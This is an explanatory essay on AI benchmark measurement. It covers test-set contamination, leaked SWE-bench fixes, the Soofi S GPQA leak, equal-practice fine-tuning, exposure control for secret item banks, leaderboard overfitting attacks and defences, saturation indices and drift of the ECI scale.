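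Both c and m are hard to determine. *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a guide to reading benchmark scores, cites a report that measured contamination of 1 to 45 per cent across six question-answering benchmarks. With p and m as in the example, contamination in that range would add between half a point and 20 points to the score. But a model doesn't necessarily memorize everything in its training data, so m may be barely higher than p.

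### An experiment with known doses

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how performance on leaked items depends on the number of copies. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. Because the whole test had leaked, c was 1 and the score was equal to m.

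With up to 10 copies of the test problems in their training data, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, which showed that the gains did not come from mathematical skill.

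For models this small, 100 copies of the test set are a large share of the training text. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of its training text. One recent open model trained on 27 trillion tokens, and reaching the same share there would take nearly 400,000 copies. The threshold of 100 therefore can't be applied directly to large models, for which it may be higher or lower. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for longer on fresh text, the effect of the copies weakened.

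Longer memorised solutions are also harder to reproduce, because the model has to get every token right. If it has a 99 per cent chance of continuing correctly at each step, it will complete a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. A higher temperature makes an error at each step more likely. With 316 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45 per cent on short solutions and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so models can probably reproduce memorised answers much more reliably on tests like MMLU and GPQA.

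### Leaked fixes and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to separate leaks from other faults. Its 500 tasks come from public code repositories. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites two faults, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

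Faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the hidden tests required particular details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

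If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent. The true limit may differ somewhat, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

Leaked solutions raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which adds 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-task benchmark. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

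OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out details, and another model judged how much each answer revealed. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did both when given only a task's ID number.

This is good evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how much the leak inflated scores. OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model could recite, so c is unknown, and a model that can recite a repair might have solved the task anyway. The two faults also interact, because when a test accepts only one function name, a model that remembers the original repair has a large advantage over one that has to work it out. Correcting the tests would therefore remove some of the benefit of the leak.

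OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. Over eight months, frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. Better models, more practice and new leaks could all have contributed to the rise. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too.

Simple checks can catch some scoring faults before anyone confuses them with leaks. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's reference solutions through a widely used test program. The solutions should have scored 100 per cent, but they scored about 70 because of a bug that the program's developers have now fixed.

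### An open model that trained on GPQA

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and published most of its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how test questions got into that data. The data included QA-base, a collection that contained reworded questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. The team meant to use only questions that the benchmarks' makers had set aside for training.

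GPQA has no training questions, but its whole test set is stored on the data-sharing site Hugging Face under the default label "train". The program that built QA-base relied on that label, so Soofi S was trained on reworded GPQA questions, including some from the hardest part, GPQA Diamond.

The team tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing wrong. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent, but it rose gradually, and scores also rose by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Outsiders found the leak soon after the release by reading the published data.

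Soofi S and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano have the same architecture but different training data, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the leak helped. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S originally led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. According to Droste and colleagues, it led by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and trailed by 0.2 points on a harder version of MMLU. The GPQA lead looks unusually large compared with these results, so the leak may account for most of it. But Soofi S also led by about 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, so some of its gain on GPQA could be real.

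If every question had leaked, c would be 1 and m would be 0.434, less than half the 0.95 in the worked example. A model can therefore get an ordinary-looking score even when diluted paraphrases of the test questions have leaked into its training data.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. It found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used to evaluate Soofi S. It now chooses training questions from a checked list instead of relying on labels, and it searches the final data for word sequences that also appear in its tests. That search would probably have missed many of these questions, since rewording and translation break up long matching sequences. The Decoder notes that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's other results on questions it had withheld from training, but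 a check by an outside laboratory would have been more convincing.

### How evaluators look for leaks

Developers who have the training data can search it directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about 5 million pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Comparing every pair is impractical for a web-sized corpus, so large developers have to use cruder filters. Outsiders who test a closed model can't search its training data at all.

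One precaution is a *canary string*, a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. But the code doesn't prevent leaks if developers don't filter for it, or if somebody copies the questions without it. It also can't protect SWE-bench's solutions, which were in public repositories before the benchmark existed. OpenAI recommends both password-protecting published test files and filtering strictly.

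Another method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text, which tends to be higher if the text was in its training data. An evaluator can check whether the model assigns higher probability to the original questions than to reworded versions, or to the published order of the questions than to shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the test file, the published order should have no advantage, and its chance of beating 999 random shuffles is one in 1,000.

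In the MATH experiment, a single copy of the test made the solutions measurably more probable without raising the score, so this method could in principle detect a leak before it affects scores. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their result may conflict with other research that found such methods of limited use on language models. A question can also seem probable because it is simple or resembles many others. And the method needs the probabilities of the input text, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

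A newly written parallel test also works on closed models. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems designed to match GSM8K. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent in some model families, and the falls tended to be larger where there were signs of memorisation. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a gap of up to 10 per cent and lists models from Mistral, Microsoft, Meta and Google among those affected.

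The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a difference in difficulty will look like a leak. A frozen model from before the original benchmark can help measure that difference. Suppose it scores 60 per cent on the old questions and 57 on the new ones, while a recent model scores 85 and 74. On the Rasch scale, the older model's drop is about 0.12 logits. The same drop would take the recent model from 85 to about 83, which leaves nine points that difficulty doesn't explain. This only works if the old questions weren't public when the frozen model was trained.

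Small leaks are hard to detect by comparing scores on published and fresh questions. If a model scores about 80 per cent on both GSM8K's 1,319 questions and a fresh set of 1,000, the difference between the scores has a standard uncertainty of about 1.7 points, so a gap of less than 3.4 points could easily be chance. Once evaluators publish the fresh questions, those can leak into training data too.

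The method's biggest gap is that comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can't show how much a model has practised on similar problems. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of school mathematics problems will do well on both tests. Work since 2024 suggests that this practice matters at least as much as leaked questions.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, 56 in all. After adjusting for training computation, the newer models scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The team then gave every model a short period of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After that, the newer models' lead was about half a point on both tests and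 no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the team fine-tuned some of the older models on the practice material but not others, which produced gaps of 9 and 22 points between the two groups. Giving both groups further practice closed these gaps almost completely. The other experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which newer models had shown no advantage. In these tests, the model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the team instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions had not changed, so the newer models' advantage probably came from being better at the format, not from having memorised the answers.

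This work comes from the group of Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the same institute, compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who prepared well for an exam and a stronger one who did not. Nobody can find out exactly how each model prepared, but an evaluator with access to the weights can give every model the same preparation before testing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken "but not unfixable".

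In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning 1,464 copies. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time before and 88 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

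The share of variation a single component explained also rose, from 70 to 86 per cent. Some of the separate strengths in ordinary scores may therefore reflect what models were trained on. This would make a single scale of ability more defensible, but only as a scale of what models could do after fine-tuning. A buyer who plans to use a model as it is needs the ordinary score, and fine-tuning may erase a real strength the buyer would have paid for. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend using both measures.

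### The limits of equal practice

The results depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Many benchmarks have no suitable practice material. For example, the standard practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

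Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the format. It then attempts each test question many times and trains towards the answer it gives most often, without being told whether that answer is right. Changing the initial question moved the score by less than 1 point. Specialised versions of one model had led the original by 27 points on average, and this method nearly eliminated the lead. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage, which suggests that they had gained more than familiarity with the test.

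Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and found that the models did almost equally well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions. Even so, anyone keeping test questions secret would have to train models on them and then make sure that no trained copy left their control.

Giving every model the same practice does not undo a leak of the test questions. A model that has memorised the answers keeps them, while the others learn only the format. Fine-tuning may weaken the memory. In the MATH experiment, training heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate practice problems made the memorised test solutions less probable. But evaluators could not count on this to remove the advantage, so they would still need secret or fresh questions.

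Closed models are a practical obstacle because some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope the method will give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. Their own experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters. If a company did the fine-tuning itself, an evaluator would have to trust that it had used only the agreed material. A certificate for a reference model would also have to specify the practice material and training settings, since the trained copy is in effect a different model.

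Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to handle, because a practice set for a test of biological weapons knowledge would be hazardous to publish, and every model trained on it could become more dangerous. But evaluators need to know how capable an open-weight model is after training, since anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it. A laboratory could keep the practice material secret, train and test the model on isolated machines, and delete the trained copies afterwards. It would have to test separately whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because training a model to answer them can weaken its refusals.

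## How long can a secret set of questions stay in use?

Each use of a secret test set risks exposing it. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the full text of every question to the developer's servers, which may keep a copy. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates can remember and pass on only a little of what they see. The developer's logs can end up in training data even if nobody intends to cheat.

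A set of questions can also become less secret even if none of them leaks. If a developer gets a score for each version of a model, it can keep the versions that happened to do well.

### Counting exposed items

Suppose an item bank holds 2,000 items and each test draws 200 of them at random. Two tests will share about 20 items (200 × 200 / 2,000). Each item has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of a given test, so the unused share of the bank after t tests is 0.9^t. That is 59 per cent after five tests, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. In the twenty-first test, about 176 of the 200 items will have appeared before.

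If the custodian instead retires every item after one use, all the questions are new each time, but the bank lasts only ten tests.

This arithmetic treats all developers as one, but each developer sees only the items that evaluators send to its own models. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year. If each of the 20 tests used new items, the bank would run out in six months, and the custodian would have to write 4,000 new items a year. If the developers submitted at about the same time each quarter, their models could all take the same 200 items, which the custodian would then retire. The bank would last two and a half years and need 800 new items a year. Comparisons would also be more precise because the models would answer the same questions. This arrangement fails if one developer's logs reach another, or if a developer submits months late, after somebody has published the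 items.

### Exposure control in human testing

Exam boards have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. A question's *exposure rate* is the share of test-takers who receive it. The rate became a concern with *adaptive* tests, in which a program estimates the test-taker's ability after each answer and chooses the next question to suit it. Such a test needs fewer questions, but unless its choices are restricted, the program keeps picking the same few excellent ones.

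The standard remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985. The examiner sets a maximum exposure rate, say 20 per cent, and simulates many tests to see how often the program selects each item. If it selects an item for 80 per cent of candidates, the examiner gives that item a pass probability of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. In the real test, each time the program selects the item, it chooses at random whether to use it, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so, and otherwise moves on to the next best. Holding back one item makes the program choose others more often, so the examiner repeats the simulation until no item exceeds the limit.

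The limit spreads exposure more evenly across items but can't reduce the total. The average exposure rate always equals the test length divided by the size of the bank, so only a shorter test or a larger bank will lower it. For a test of 200 items from a bank of 2,000, the average rate is 10 per cent.

Exam boards also rotate their questions, resting one pool while another is in use. This works for people because they forget and because new candidates replace old ones. Resting an item doesn't reduce its exposure when testing AI models, because server logs keep the questions. Rotation still has some value because a leak from one pool leaves the others intact, but exposed items eventually have to be retired.

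### Adaptive tests for language models

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that applies the adaptive method to five public benchmarks. It uses the three-parameter model, fitted to the answers of more than 3,000 language models. Each test starts with an ability estimate of 0. After each answer, ATLAS updates the estimate, ranks the remaining items by how much information they would add, and picks one of the top five at random. The test stops when the uncertainty of the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, but it always uses at least 30 items and at most 500.

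The table shows the results at the strictest threshold. The error is the average distance from the ability that the full bank would give, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. The last column is the overlap that random tests of the same length would have, which is the test length divided by the bank size.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items per test | Error (ATLAS / 100 random items) | Overlap between two tests | Overlap with random selection |
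|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 / 0.240 | 11% | 0.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 / 0.103 | 17% | 8% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 / 0.167 | 18% | 7% |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 / 0.183 | 19% | 11% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 / 0.150 | 21% | 5% |

Li and colleagues report that ATLAS uses up to 90 per cent fewer items than the full benchmark, but a random sample of 100 items saves about as much. Compared with that random sample, ATLAS halved the error on ARC with slightly fewer items. On GSM8K it only matched the random sample's error, but used 70 items instead of 100.

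Across all the thresholds, two tests shared between 11 and 24 per cent of their items. Li and colleagues call this overlap low, which it is compared with the 100 per cent overlap of a fixed test. But it is well above what random selection would give, because the program repeatedly selects the most informative items.

Li and colleagues report average exposure rates below 12 per cent, including 3.9 per cent for HellaSwag. But a 41-item test uses only 0.7 per cent of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. The two figures agree if the reported average leaves out items that no model received, in which case ATLAS used only about 1,060 items. A custodian who retired items after one use would then get about 26 tests from those items, not the 136 that the full bank suggests. ATLAS could go on to the unused items after that, but it would need more of them for the same precision.

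ATLAS helps little when the question bank is small. Li and colleagues also ran it on individual MMLU subjects. College chemistry has 77 items, and the strictest threshold required all of them, so every test was identical. The loosest threshold cut the test to about 18 items, but two tests still shared 42 per cent of them.

Overlap is probably higher than these averages for the strongest models. The models in the study ranged from nearly random to highly capable, so the program gave them items from different parts of the bank. Frontier models have similar abilities and would all receive the same hard items. A custodian would need to know how many items in the bank are hard enough for frontier models. If only 500 of the 2,000 are, 40-item tests will use them up in about twelve rounds.

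Before an adaptive test can start, the custodian has to calibrate the items. It can do most of this by running open models on its own machines, which exposes nothing. But nearly all open models fail the hardest items, so the custodian can measure the difficulty of those items precisely only by showing them to closed models.

### What a developer can learn from scores

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 60 per cent, and an evaluator tests each on a different random set of 200 items. Each score has a standard uncertainty of about 3.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 65 per cent, and the highest of 27 would average about 67, even though all the versions are equally good. If all the versions answer the same 200 questions, the effect is smaller, because similar models tend to get the same questions right.

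*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has no fixed set of questions to leak, but it let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

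In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual form of this scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Some of the gain could be legitimate, since developers are supposed to try several versions and keep the best. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the live site in which submitting identical copies of a model brought an advantage, which can only be due to luck. A custodian could remove most of the advantage due to luck by retesting the chosen version on new items and publishing only the second score.

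A developer who combines many scores can learn about the secret answers as well as which version is best. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test with two possible answers to each question. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and takes the majority answer to each question among them. The majority vote combines the kept sheets' slight advantages over chance. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the final sheet should score about 61 per cent on the test but 50 per cent on new questions.

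### Reusing a hidden test set safely

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a defence called the reusable holdout in *Science*. The test's host compares each model's score on the public training data with its score on the hidden data. If the scores are close, the host reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the host reports the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden set becomes less reliable mainly through the second kind of answer, so the host can answer many more requests than if it always reported the exact hidden score.

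This defence needs training data drawn from the same source as the test, and most tests of frontier models have none. If the host must score every submission accurately, and developers choose each submission based on earlier scores, the number of items required by any such method grows at least with the square root of the number of submissions. A hundred times as many submissions therefore need at least ten times as many items.

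Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gets around the limit by promising less. The host reports a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the previous best by at least that margin. Otherwise, the host repeats the old score. Suppose the best score is 60 per cent and the margin is 2 points. If the developer's next model scores 61.3, the host reports 60 again, but if it scores 62.7, the host reports 62. The host can announce at most 20 new scores between 60 and 100 per cent, however many models the developer submits, so little information leaks. For a given accuracy, the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 roughly doubles it.

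Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking hardly changed. This shows that the method does little harm, but not that it was needed, because the contestants had barely overfitted to the hidden data. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who act only on clear improvements already behave as if the Ladder were in place, which would explain why there was so little overfitting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the assumption that researchers behave this way the leaderboard principle.

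Two of the Ladder's assumptions fit secret tests of language models badly. The first is that only the answers have to stay secret. That is enough in a Kaggle contest, where the questions are public, because contestants can't easily look up something like how people rated a photo. But a developer who logs a mathematics problem can pay an expert to solve it and train on the solution. The Ladder's guarantees don't cover this, because they apply only to information that leaks through scores.

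The other assumption is that there is a single score to beat. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines benchmarks that report several scores, such as one for each subject. Users who care mostly about coding will weight these scores differently from users who care mostly about law, and each weighting has its own best model. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, so the host has many more occasions to release information. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of items required grows exponentially with the number of scores until it reaches the number given by the square-root rule, which the Ladder was meant to avoid.

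They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a *router*, a program that sends each question to one of two existing models, here by a random rule. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker built a final router by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the host revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the host revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. The final router came first on the reused questions in 49 per cent of trials with overall scores and 95 per cent with task scores. It never came first on the held-out questions. On HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests, the two rates were 0.8 and 99 per cent.

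No real evaluator would accept 32,768 submissions from one developer, and even the attack on LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, took 2,048. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem, but the older evidence they cite is reassuring. An analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little serious overfitting, and on new versions of image tests, absolute scores shifted but newer models largely kept their lead. If a custodian allows each developer a few submissions a year and rounds the scores, logged questions are probably a greater risk than developers exploiting the results.

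### Do private benchmarks last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against secret sets. It studied the *saturation* of 60 text benchmarks, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, and no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. The paper concludes that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

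Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, the top score was 99.2 per cent and the fifth-highest was 98.2, which gives an uncertainty of 3.4 points, an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92.

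The formula divides by √n, whereas the textbook formula for sampling error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues made this change to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats the 500 items of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. With all 500, the uncertainty falls to 0.7 points and S to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When they recalculated the index with the full test size, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore fairly dependable, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the choice of √n over n.

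The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weaker still, because only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 50 per cent to 25, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private benchmarks were saturated. A sample this small could therefore easily miss a large benefit. It is too small to establish the claim, made in slides from June 2026 also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), that private test sets are among the safeguards that don't prevent saturation.

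Saturation is also a poor measure of whether secrecy worked. Questions are kept secret so that models can't score higher by having seen them, but a secret arithmetic test, for example, will still saturate when several models master arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark is valid, saturation near its ceiling can mean real progress.

The index doesn't distinguish mastery from a temporary standstill either. Akhtar and colleagues define a saturated benchmark as one on which the best models are both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, but their formula uses the highest score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench got an S of 0.99 although its top models scored about 79 per cent. They call such a standstill *stagnation*. A better kind of model can end it, and Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

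The study is more useful on other factors that affect how long a benchmark lasts. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the factors together. The other was size. Larger tests were less saturated, but some of that relationship arises because test size is used to calculate the saturation index. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

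These results suggest that a secret bank can fail in two unrelated ways. Its items may become known, or they may become too easy. Exposure control helps only with the first problem. To address the second, the custodian has to keep adding harder items. If every leading model passes the bank, it may need replacing even though it is still perfectly secret.

### Public, semi-private and reserve sets

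Many test makers divide their items into tiers, so that exposing one tier doesn't spoil the rest. Kaggle uses two. In the photo contest, 3,600 images determined the ranking shown during the competition, and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. Contestants could adapt to the first set but got no feedback from the second until the competition had closed.

ARC-AGI adds a third tier. Its second version, released in 2025, has a large public training set and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, which are public, semi-private and private. Researchers can study the public puzzles. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' services, and accept that those companies could in principle have kept the puzzles. They reserve the private set for a contest on Kaggle, where entries run without internet access so that the puzzles never reach an outside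 server. This means the best closed models can't be tested on the private set. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also holds some prompts in reserve for its safety tests.

An evaluator can also check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the semi-private and reserve sets, much as researchers compared scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, but the sets have to be large. If a model scores about 70 per cent, the difference between its scores on two sets of 120 items has a standard uncertainty of about 6 points, so only a difference of more than 12 points would stand out. With 1,000 items in each set, a difference of about 4 points would be enough.

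For a closed model, each check also uses up part of the reserve. A custodian with 1,000 reserve items can use them all in a single sensitive check, or split them into five blocks of 200 for five checks, each of which would detect only gaps of more than about 7 points. It makes sense to save the checks for occasions when a leak would matter most, such as after a sudden jump in one developer's scores.

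Secrecy makes a test harder to trust, because outsiders can't inspect the questions. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the content of a test private while publishing its design: what it is meant to measure, how it is scored, and the evidence that the scores mean what they should. They point to the SAT, the American college admission test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps questions that are still in use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly publishes the protocols for its face-recognition tests but often keeps the images secret, even after a test is over.

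Developers can also learn from a published design what to practise, and practice on similar problems can raise scores without any leak. Truong and colleagues describe a result from economics that could limit this. An employer can push workers to spread their effort over all their tasks by announcing two possible sets of performance weights without saying which will apply. An evaluator could do the same by publishing the full list of skills a test may cover and drawing some of them at random each time. Developers would then have to prepare for the whole list, and if the list is broad enough, that is close to making the model better.

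## Why does the scale drift, and can the drift be corrected?

If a custodian keeps retiring old questions and adding harder ones, the test will be entirely new after a few years. Scores from the beginning and end of that period are comparable only if the scale has stayed the same. *Drift* is a change in what a score means when the measured ability has not changed. It can happen when questions become easier or harder, when analysts refit the scale to new data, or when the models that set the scale's zero and unit go out of service or fall too far behind the frontier.

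### When items change

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of educational tests, call a change in an item's difficulty *item parameter drift*. An item on a school exam may become easier because teachers have started to cover its topic. An item on an AI test may change in difficulty because its answer leaks, a website it relies on changes, or a new tool does the hard part. For example, multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is difficult for a model working unaided but trivial for one that can run code.

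If a fifth of the items become one logit easier, a model's estimated ability rises by roughly 0.2 logits, even though it is no more capable. Retesting a frozen reference model can help narrow down the cause, since a changed website affects its score but a leak into newer models' training data doesn't. If the custodian suspects a new tool, they can remove it and repeat the test.

### When the fit changes

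Epoch AI fits the ECI to all its data at once, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Suppose the main evidence about a model is a score of 50 per cent on one benchmark, so its estimated capability is close to the benchmark's estimated difficulty. If ten newer models then do worse on that benchmark than expected from their other scores, the refit raises both estimates.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that such values may shift slightly. The table below compares values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, with values Epoch AI later published for models up to August 2026.

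| Model | Earlier ECI | Later ECI | Change | Later 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.4 | +1.5 | 144.2 to 147.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Llama 2-70B | 113.6 | 113.6 | −0.1 | 106.0 to 117.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
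| Phi-1.5 | 84.9 | 90.7 | +5.8 | 66.6 to 100.7 |

GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro between the two tables. Their later intervals overlap almost completely, so the data never clearly established which was stronger. The largest changes are among small, old models, but even these are well within the stated uncertainty.

New scores and benchmarks probably account for much of the difference. The statistical method may also have differed, since Epoch AI introduced its Bayesian fit in 2026. A change of unit can't explain the pattern, because it would have moved every model in proportion to its distance from the fixed point at 130. LLaMA-7B moved about 12 per cent closer to 130, and the same proportion would have raised Llama 2-70B by about two points, but its score didn't change.

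### Fixed points that outsiders can no longer run

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130, and GPT-5, set at 150, fix the ECI scale. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, and requests to it now fail. Partner companies set their own retirement dates. Soracom's *Amazon Bedrock* notice gave 1 March 2026 as the end of support on Amazon's service.

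OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, though some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that. On Microsoft's Azure service, the model's retirement date is 5 February 2027, according to *Clarification on OAI model expiration date*.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic made this promise a week after retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the wording appears to cover that model. The company says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. It acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to make comparisons, and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. OpenAI makes no promise about weights in its retirement notice. In *Developer api/concern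 gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI to disclose whether it keeps or deletes them.

A model may remain available but stop accepting the settings listed in its certificate. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, so a laboratory using that version can't follow a procedure that specifies a temperature.

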